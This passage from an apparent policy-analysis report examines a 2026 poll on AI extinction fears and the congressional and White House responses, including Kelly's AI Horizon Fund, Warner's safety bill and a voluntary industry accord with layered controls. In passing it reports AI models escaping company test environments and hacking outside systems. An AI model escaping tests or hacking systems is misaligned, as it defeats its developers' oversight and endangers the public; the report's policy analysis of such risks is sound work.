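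The poll does not refute either argument. Bolt could attribute the 63% to successful marketing and cite the 26% who agreed that the warnings were marketing, although about twice as many respondents thought the leaders were sincere. The suspicion in The American Prospect is harder to compare with the poll, because a chief executive could sincerely fear extinction and also welcome a reason to spend less. The public has no special knowledge of the companies' accounts or their executives' motives, so if majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous, it is also a poor guide to whether either argument is right.

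### Gallego and the monster

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, argued for much the same thing as Van Hollen. "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is on the loose," he said, in remarks that Blog for Arizona published on 18 September in *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026). He contrasted AI with the internet, which had no autonomy when people switched it on, and with nuclear weapons, which could not decide to drop themselves. He proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI and accused Trump of dismissing the need for guardrails.

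In these remarks, Gallego relied on what AI researchers had said. He cited Coxon's warning that AI could become "smart enough to kill us" and Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. His argument did not use the 63% figure, which would not have strengthened it much. The Frankenstein comparison works because the warning comes from the people who made the monster, and a poll of other people does not add to their authority. The line was also older than the poll. *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026), a 14 September article about lawmakers who wanted guardrails before the midterms, had used a nearly identical quotation as its headline.

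Either Gallego or the website Blog for Arizona combined two people's statements and so attributed one researcher's estimate to the whole industry. Blog for Arizona has Gallego citing Hubinger as saying that the industry "earnestly believes" there is more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The 10% was Hubinger's own estimate. Coxon said that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it *could* kill everyone.

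## What did Senator Mark Kelly say, and what part did the figure play?

Arizona's other Democratic senator, Mark Kelly, also called on Congress to act when the Phoenix television station ABC15 interviewed him. The station framed his call around the 63% figure, but that framing shows what its editors thought would interest viewers, so it is weak evidence of what persuaded Kelly. His Senate speech on 22 September, six days after Politico published the poll, is better evidence because he chose the numbers in it himself.

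### The master alarm

Kelly flew the space shuttle before he went into politics, and he opened his speech with what that had taught him. According to the extracts in Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026), he said that on the shuttle there was "always a catastrophic failure lurking around every corner." A pilot may have to deal with a cooling problem and an electrical failure at once while mission control contradicts the instruments. Kelly said a pilot should then ignore the noise, evaluate the numbers and listen when an alarm goes off.

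Kelly said the master alarm on AI was already flashing and "nobody is steering the ship." At such a moment, he said, "you don't write a strongly worded letter," form a committee or leave your post for a seven-week vacation. The vacation was the House's campaign break, but the other two criticisms applied to fellow Democrats. Liccardo had written to Johnson asking him to bring the House back, and Gallego had proposed a select committee only days before.

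The comparison supports acting quickly better than it supports any particular action. A shuttle's master alarm goes off when a reading leaves its safe range, and the crew then turns to a checklist that engineers wrote before the launch. The alarm about AI came partly from real incidents but mostly from people predicting what future systems might do, and there was no agreed checklist. Johnson had used much the same point as a reason to wait. Kelly would presumably answer that a crew without a checklist still has to fly the shuttle. The poll also differs from an instrument reading because it recorded the opinions of 2,064 members of the American public about the end of humanity and didn't measure AI systems directly.

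Kelly quoted people in the industry on the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade." Coxon had said "could," but "the chance that" keeps most of the uncertainty. Kelly represented Johnson's remarks less accurately. Johnson had said that Congress was less qualified than AI developers to understand the technology, but also that some guardrails were necessary. According to Kelly, the Speaker said that Congress "isn't qualified" to make guardrails and wanted "a summit someday." The White House meeting took place a week later.

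He also said that the president "calls Americans' fears" a hoax and a sick conspiracy. Trump had called the danger itself a hoax and had described a conspiracy against AI and data centers. Kelly's wording recast Trump's argument about technology as an insult to voters. The 63% figure would have suited that accusation well, since 60% of Trump's own voters saw at least a moderate risk, but Kelly used 80%.

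### Why 80% was the better number for him

Kelly told the Senate that Americans have different positions on AI "but they agree on this," and said 80% wanted something from their lawmakers. Blog for Arizona introduced the line as a reminder of how concerned people were about AI and of the need to regulate it. Kelly's 80% is a different kind of figure from the 63%, which measures belief about a danger.

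For a senator who wants legislation, the 80% figure is better evidence than the 63% figure because it measures what people want Congress to do. An opponent can answer the 63% figure by saying that people are mistaken, as Trump in effect did, and that Congress should not legislate against an imaginary danger. To dismiss the 80% figure, the opponent would have to say that Congress should ignore what most people ask of it.

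A total of 80% is also stronger evidence than 63% that the two sides agree. Suppose Trump voters were a third of the people in the poll and only half of them wanted action. For the total to reach 80%, 95% of everyone else would have had to want it, which is hard to believe. So a total of 80% nearly guarantees a majority among Trump voters, even without a breakdown. A total of 63% would require only about 70% of everyone else, so it doesn't guarantee that majority. Without Public First's separate figures for Trump voters, the Politico poll would not have shown that most of them saw a risk.

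Kelly's 80% is well above the 59% who wanted strict regulation in the Rutgers survey and the 65% in Annenberg's who thought the government had done too little. Gaps of 15 points or more between national polls usually come from question wording or timing, and rarely from chance. If the question behind Kelly's number was broad, the 80% could include people who want tests for frontier models, people who want help for laid-off workers and people who mainly want fewer data centers, and these groups might well oppose one another's bills.

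That breadth suited Kelly because his bill was about jobs. If he had told the Senate that 63% of Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity, he would have invited the question of what his bill did about that risk.

### Who would pay into the AI Horizon Fund, and who would benefit

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on Thursday 24 September. It would create a federal trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund, for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). New taxes on the largest technology companies would finance it, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The companies would pay tax on their digital advertising revenue, on "excess profits" from AI, and on the use of their AI, which the government would measure by the data it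 generates.

These taxes would fall on different companies at different times. A company that sells a lot of advertising would owe the advertising tax even in a year when its AI products failed, and a company that sells only AI subscriptions would not owe it. The usage tax would rise as people used AI more, whether or not anyone made a profit from it. A developer that was still losing money would owe no excess-profits tax, however many jobs its models had replaced. Roll Call noted that the bill depends on high profits at these companies, which applies most to the excess-profits tax.

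The usage tax comes closest to charging companies for the disruption they cause, but the amount of data an AI system generates is a loose measure of that disruption. A system that answers "approve" or "reject" to loan applications could replace a whole department while producing far less text than a chatbot that writes long bedtime stories, which puts few people out of work.

Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. A council of AI experts, including some from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee it. The money would pay for several things:

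- grants for paid service programs that lead to careers in work that relies on human judgment, trust or physical presence
- support for entrepreneurs and small businesses
- unemployment benefits of at least 75% of a worker's previous wage, for 26 weeks

Companies would also contribute to power and water infrastructure, according to *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a report for the Phoenix radio station KTAR. Kelly's 2025 plan included this, but Roll Call did not list it among the bill's programs.

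Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full 26 weeks. If the fund paid the whole benefit, the initial $30 billion would cover roughly 1.5 million such people and leave nothing for the grants. It would cover more people if it paid only the increase over existing benefits. According to Kelly's 2025 press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, there could be 12 million job transitions by 2030. Many of those people would move straight from one job to another, and few would need the full 26 weeks. But if a quarter of them did, the taxes would have to raise tens of billions of dollars more. Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes would raise each year and had no answer by publication.

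Kelly's bill, which would tax AI companies' revenue without changing who owns them, had no co-sponsors on 25 September, and the Senate had about a week of work left before the election. A bill that Sanders introduced in June, also without co-sponsors, went much further. Sanders wanted the public to own and vote shares in AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time tax, to be paid in stock, on those with annual sales above $200 million, leaving the government with half of each company. The government would use the proceeds for dividends to taxpayers and for social programs.

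### Does a jobs bill answer a fear of extinction?

Roll Call's account of the bill includes no requirement for companies to test frontier models, report incidents or slow their work. The bill's programs are for workers and businesses, though its stated purposes include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence," which could be read loosely to cover safety research.

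Kelly's supporters read the bill the same way. His office collected their statements in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), and nearly all are about jobs, training and who should pay. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters union, praised the bill's focus on "the dignity of work." Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin," but then praised the tax and the help for workers. Stephen Roe Lewis, the governor of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, mentioned consistent monitoring of AI, but to make sure that big companies were not the only ones to benefit.

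The day after Kelly's speech, and the day before he introduced his own bill, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled one aimed directly at the danger of extinction. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. Whether or not a ban is wise, someone who feared extinction could see how the bill was meant to help.

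Kelly's taxes might slightly reduce the danger as a side effect. A tax on usage makes AI more expensive to run, and a tax on excess profits lowers the reward for winning the race that Coxon described. Neither would do much about Amodei's main worry, AI speeding up research inside the companies, unless the usage tax also covered the companies' own use of their AI. The fund would also give Washington a reason to want AI companies to grow, because unemployment benefits and grants would depend on the companies' payments.

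Kelly did not directly answer the objection that his bill does not address the extinction risk. His closest response was "We can do both," by which he meant leading on innovation and protecting workers. He introduced the bill by saying that "we can't expect corporations to help us out of the goodness of their hearts." That is a reason to tax companies and could equally justify regulating them, but Kelly applied it only to money.

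Kelly connected the two fears in another passage, which O'Sullivan quoted. He said Arizonans wake up wondering whether their job will disappear that day, and whether their children will have careers "or have a future at all." Parents may well feel these as one worry, but they are separate problems for a legislator, because better unemployment benefits would not stop AI from killing people.

The two worries are also not equally common. Roll Call cited an August Gallup survey in which 27% of respondents worried that technology could soon make their own job obsolete. More than twice that share of respondents in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The questions are too different for a close comparison, since "worried" is a stronger word than "moderate," and people can worry about other people's jobs as well as their own. Still, a politician going by these two numbers alone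 would probably not have started with a jobs bill.

The best defense of Kelly is that a senator can introduce a bill about jobs and also vote for one about safety. He had shown some interest in the safety of frontier models earlier in 2026, when Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI. As Kelly understood it, the order would have set up a voluntary process for government agencies to evaluate some of these models. In an essay he publicized in Senator Mark Kelly's *READ*, he attacked Trump for giving in to "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last." That implies some support for evaluations, though he mainly objected to tech executives' influence. His broader AI plan also covered safety for commercial users and in the military, according to Roll Call.

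His other work on AI concerned more ordinary harms than human extinction. Senator Mark Kelly's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced* describes proposals to protect older people from AI scams and deceptive chatbots, and a bipartisan bill from June to study how AI tools affect them. Senator Mark Kelly's *ICYMI* reports that he previewed a bill at an AI festival to bring developers and communities together early when companies plan new AI infrastructure.

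### From partners to taxpayers

Kelly had proposed the AI Horizon Fund a year earlier, on 17 September 2025, in a plan called AI for America. He treated the AI companies as partners in that plan, writing that he wanted to work "hand-in-hand with our greatest innovators" and proposing a fund "fueled by contributions from leading AI companies." Sherwood News' *Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to pay into a fund* described the idea as the top frontier companies coming together to pitch in. By September 2026, Kelly wanted taxes instead of contributions, and he said the companies were "getting rich off of a technology" that they had trained on what the rest of humanity had discovered and written.

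Kelly was already appealing to public opinion in 2025, when he warned the companies that they risked "undermining public support for their continued growth" if they did not share their gains. Axios, in an article that his office reprinted in Senator Mark Kelly's *In the News*, called Kelly's plan a sharp departure from the White House's approach and saw no clear path for it.

At the time, Kelly was worried about job losses. Two weeks after he released the plan, he told an audience that Americans could lose millions of jobs over the next decade if elected officials did not get ahead of the problem, as Chalfant (2025) reported in *AI could spur millions of layoffs, Kelly warns*. He also called AI a "tremendous opportunity."

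In January 2026, Kelly doubted that voters were paying much attention to AI. Axios' *Sen. Mark Kelly* (2026) reported his view that rising costs mattered more to people than the promise of AI or the race with China. He said that a parent who cannot afford a child's soccer will not care that AI may one day solve medical problems. He thought AI had a "ways to go" before it became a more pertinent election issue, and that even data centers, probably the part of AI voters noticed most, were not among their "top three things." He still hoped to turn his plan into a series of bills that year.

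Kelly soon connected AI with the cost of living. In a conversation with Bob Costa of CBS, excerpted by Senator Mark Kelly's office (2026), he said that half of Americans were having a hard time affording food, then turned immediately to workers who fear, as they drive to work, that AI is about to take their jobs. At the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he said Congress must help decide how to regulate AI and called his approach "worker centric," according to MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation*. In the September speech, he talked about workers again but raised the threat of extinction first.

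The 63% figure does not show that Kelly was wrong in January. His claim was about how much the issue matters to voters compared with others, while Public First asked people how large the risk was. Someone could call the risk "moderate" and still vote based on grocery prices. The 80% figure does not show he was wrong either, since people can want Congress to act on an issue they rank tenth.

Kelly may also have had presidential voters in mind. Roll Call called him a "much-discussed 2028 presidential hopeful," and on the day he introduced the bill, ABC15 published Ciletti's *Arizona Senator Mark Kelly talks to ABC15 about possible presidential run* (2026). A presidential candidate has good reason to show that he takes a frightening subject seriously, and a tax on technology companies that pays for unemployment benefits is probably easier to explain to voters than a testing regime for frontier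 models. But neither ambition nor the poll can explain the timing of the fund, because Kelly had proposed it 364 days before Politico published the 63% figure and had said in January that he wanted to turn the plan into bills in 2026.

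## What did the White House and Congress do in the weeks after?

Within two weeks of the poll, senators had put forward two very different bills on dangerous AI, and neither came close to passing. The White House instead persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary agreement. The companies signed it on 29 September, the same day one senator blocked the second bill.

### A ban, and a compromise that stalled

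Sanders and Casar's bill, which they unveiled on 23 September, was the more drastic. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*

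Public First had asked about a pause similar to the one in this bill, and 48% of respondents wanted one. None of the reported questions covered a permanent ban, which goes much further. Sanders had announced the bill before the survey began.

Republicans controlled the Senate, so a bill from Sanders had little chance there. A compromise between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, looked more promising. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, though the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. The negotiators wanted to legally require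 AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and to let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The "following week" was the week of the poll. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the morning of 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said he was "frustrated by that."

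The most promising bill lost momentum in the same two weeks that the 63% figure was circulating. The poll may still have worried some senators, but it could not settle their dispute over what a law should contain. They already agreed there was a danger, and nobody had asked the public about a duty of care or overriding state laws.

### Lunch with the president

On 29 September, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people use government services. He promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI and not to support calls for guardrails, according to the Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He then had lunch with Johnson, several Cabinet members and a group of technology executives. Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left. The other guests included Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg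 of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the agreement for his company the same day Altman gave the keynote speech at its developer conference.

Johnson, who spoke to reporters first, called the agreement "a statement of principles" and said it contained voluntary commitments and set expectations for the industry, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Two weeks earlier he had said he would recall the House if there were a solution to vote on. Now he said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue deliberating, but he did not commit to writing legislation, according to Roll Call.

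Trump then joined him. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." He called the agreement "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another because their businesses would be at risk if something went wrong. He also compared it to a constitution, saying "the biggest people in the world signed that," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Vice President JD Vance also spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

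Neither Trump nor Johnson mentioned the Politico poll in the remarks these outlets published. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the meeting was "aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology," and Roll Call wrote that the public was growing more skeptical of AI. Neither description included a figure.

Trump discussed popularity only in relation to data centers. He said the executives had agreed to win over local opponents by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs, and predicted that data centers would become "very popular." He suggested that the data centers would have to go overseas if the opposition continued. He had treated the fear of extinction as a hoax, but he had a practical reason to take local opposition seriously, because it could stop construction.

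Altman came closer to acknowledging the fear of AI itself. In a television interview on 29 September, the day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, he said the company was pacing its progress and wanted to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety." He appealed to public opinion only in general terms and didn't cite a number either.

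### What the companies signed

Trump posted the agreement online late that Tuesday, with a page for signatures. Duball called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while other outlets called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai signed it. Bezos had come to the lunch, but Amazon did not sign.

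The fullest account of the terms comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
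2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The document said it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but Mascellino noted that it created no new regulatory requirements.

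Public companies check their accounts similarly, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the law requires those audits, accounting rules specify what the auditor looks for, and executives who falsify the accounts can go to prison. An AI auditor under the accord would check whether a company's own controls were working, but common standards for those controls did not yet exist. Controls that were too modest could work as designed and still leave a dangerous model in use.

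Trump predicted that the companies would police one another, but the auditors' reports go to each company's own board. A company would usually learn of a competitor's problem only if the competitor disclosed it or the damage became public.

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. The administration also already had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, Executive Order 14409. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators had complained in a letter that nobody knew how the framework was supposed to work. Warner's office published the letter under the title *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

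The outside evaluators in the accord resemble the first step of the plan Amodei published on 12 September. The four layers omit his next step, common limits on the rate of progress, so a company could follow all of them without slowing down. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks, who had told the companies to act without waiting for the government, was more satisfied and said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

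Outside experts also disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute two weeks later, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

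Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Six days earlier, Sanders had proposed a ban on "superintelligence." Under the order, federal agencies would use nearly the same term for all AI, including a chatbot that helps people apply for a passport.

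### Warner asks and Cruz objects

Earlier that Tuesday, Mark Warner asked on the Senate floor for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. This procedure, the fastest way to pass a bill, lets the Senate skip a vote. Any senator can block it, but only by objecting in public.

Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner told the Senate that he had pared the request down as far as possible.

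If there were another attack like the one on Hugging Face, Warner's bill would require the developer to report it by a fixed deadline. None of the accord's four layers requires the developer to tell the government or the victim. Under the accord, the developer's own staff and auditor should find out which control failed, and its board should make sure someone fixes it.

The 45-day rule might have done less to prevent such an attack, because the summer's incidents began in the companies' own test environments. A model can escape from a test long before its developer plans to release it. The accord explicitly covers training as well as deployment, an advantage over a rule tied to the release date. Once it had written its technical standards, Warner's board could have used them to fill that gap.

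Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. He gave several reasons for opposing Warner's:

- It would give the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges."
- Federal standards also had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws."
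- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate hastily or "in a closed manner," and both parties needed to be involved.

Cruz's procedural complaint had some merit, since unanimous consent would have skipped the committee stage, where senators of both parties could have amended the bill. But he chaired the committee and had just said it would not act before the election. His complaint about authority is harder to assess. If Stan's account of the bipartisan draft was accurate, its negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, so Cruz may have objected mainly to who would hold that power.

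Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, argued that voluntary rules would fail because of money. He asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price. The next morning, Basu described some evidence for Schatz's suspicion. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and The New York Times had reported that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. On the other hand, Altman had said that OpenAI would delay its own IPO until it could make confident decisions about safety, though the company could reverse that voluntary decision.

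Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited the incidents AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks and acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to address the risks. He said the bill could be part of a broader approach to help people "maintain control."

None of these senators mentioned the Politico poll in the parts of the debate that Roll Call reported. Warner appealed to a consensus among his colleagues, saying that every member he had talked to in either party thought Congress needed to act. The 63% figure would have helped him little against Cruz, who agreed that the danger deserved attention but objected to how the bill dealt with it.

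The bill's origins also predate the poll. In July, Warner had proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would have required testing of the most advanced models before deployment but left incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). AI was by then a defining issue of his re-election campaign. By September he wanted reporting to be mandatory too, and the summer's incidents are a more likely reason for that change than a poll about extinction. He had originally planned to make his request on 24 September, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*.

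Two Republicans outside the floor debate took different positions from Cruz. Thom Tillis of North Carolina doubted that one meeting could settle AI regulation and thought the priority was to start the process. He suggested finding out which rules the industry could accept and perhaps creating a certification, like the international standards for quality management. A certification would require more of the companies than a promise, but less than Warner's enforceable standards.

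Josh Hawley went further that day, calling in a Washington Post opinion article for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment. He also planned a bill to make AI companies legally liable for certain harms. He agreed with Warner about testing, but according to Roll Call his reason was national security. A senator can support testing for that reason without believing that AI might destroy humanity or relying on a poll about it.

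### From October to December

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill and expected Congress to be away until after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate. Schatz thought senators should take up AI in the lame-duck session, and return early only if it caused a catastrophe before the election.

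Other Democrats kept writing proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. On the day the draft was released, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks.

Trump had said on 29 September that about ten people would watch over the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This may have been the group he had promised. All three men worked for Trump, so the group offered less independence than the accord's outside auditors were supposed to provide.

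Trump's position on guardrails kept changing. He had rejected them on the morning of the White House lunch, but in early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* The two November statements are compatible if he meant light or voluntary guardrails, like those in the accord. The condition he attached concerned China, not American public opinion.

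By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differed in how much else they would require:

| Proposal | Main difference |
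|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act, which had one Republican backer, comes closest to the slowdown Amodei had asked for, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so none would meet the condition Cruz had set in September. The FRONTIER Act was already before the House when Politico published its poll, so the 63% figure could not have prompted the bill, though its sponsors could still cite it in support.

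## Does the figure show what it was used to show?

In September 2026, people used the 63% figure to suggest that most Americans fear extinction, that this fear crosses party lines, that the public wants a pause in AI development, and that voters are demanding action from Congress. Other pollsters asked about the same subjects that autumn, mostly in different words. Their results support some of these claims far better than others.

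### Do most Americans fear extinction?

Poll results on this subject depend heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival." A week later Reuters and Ipsos published a poll in which 62% of registered voters worried that AI might get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results. But when the magazine The Argument asked registered voters in early June whether AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, only 27% said it was, according to Jain.

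| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October 2026 | Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |
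| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

"Likely" usually means more likely than not. A person can reasonably be "concerned" about even a 1% chance of extinction, especially when the threat only has to be potential. "Moderate risk" falls in between. Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, would probably have counted toward Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63%, but not toward The Argument's 27% unless his estimate is far above 10%. The same people could therefore have produced all three results without changing their minds.

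Some of the difference could still come from timing, since The Argument finished its poll before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. But broader opinion about AI moved slowly over those months. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier, according to Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A rise that small could be chance. Beliefs about extinction may have changed faster, but wording probably explains most of the 36-point gap between Politico's result and The Argument's.

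The polls agree more closely on the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very concerned," and in Politico's, 37% called the risk "significant" or "almost certain." The match is partly luck, because the questions were different. Even so, a politician would have better evidence for saying that more than a third of Americans were seriously worried than for saying that most were.

Respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Someone who pictured terrorists using AI to design a virus could have told Politico's pollster that the risk was significant without sharing Coxon's fear of a superintelligence that nobody controls. The difference matters for legislation because rules that keep dangerous tools away from criminals do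 little to control an AI that acts by itself. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is compatible with Quinnipiac's result because a person can worry about both and still worry more about other humans.

The 63% figure supports the claim that most Americans took the possibility of extinction seriously, but not that most expected it. The Argument's poll suggests that most did not.

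### Does the fear cross party lines?

It did in 2023, when YouGov found that similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Politico found that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while YouGov found that 44% of conservatives were concerned about it. These figures seem to conflict partly because many people who voted for Trump in 2024 do not call themselves conservative. The questions also differed, and a Trump voter might call the risk "moderate" without being concerned about it. A politician can accurately say that most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, but YouGov's result contradicts the claim that most conservatives feared the end of humanity.

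Other questions about AI produced wider gaps between the parties than Politico's did. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI "very serious," according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC on 24–28 September, in which three-quarters of Democrats and just over half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI, Want More Federal Oversight* (2026) described a similar division over whether the government had done enough to regulate AI.

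| Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Federal government has not done enough to regulate AI (CNN) | 85% | 63% | 22 points |
| Support stricter regulation of AI (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 points |
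| At least a moderate risk to humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

In most rows, "left" and "right" mean Democrats and Republicans. In YouGov's question about the end of humanity they mean liberals and conservatives, and in Politico's they mean Harris and Trump voters.

Politico's gap is the second smallest in the table, so anyone who relied on that poll alone would have thought the country was more united than it was. Yet in five of the seven rows, a majority on the right gave the worried answer, which would be unusual for most issues that divide the parties. Those majorities are more useful than the size of the gap to a Republican senator deciding whether a safety bill would anger his voters.

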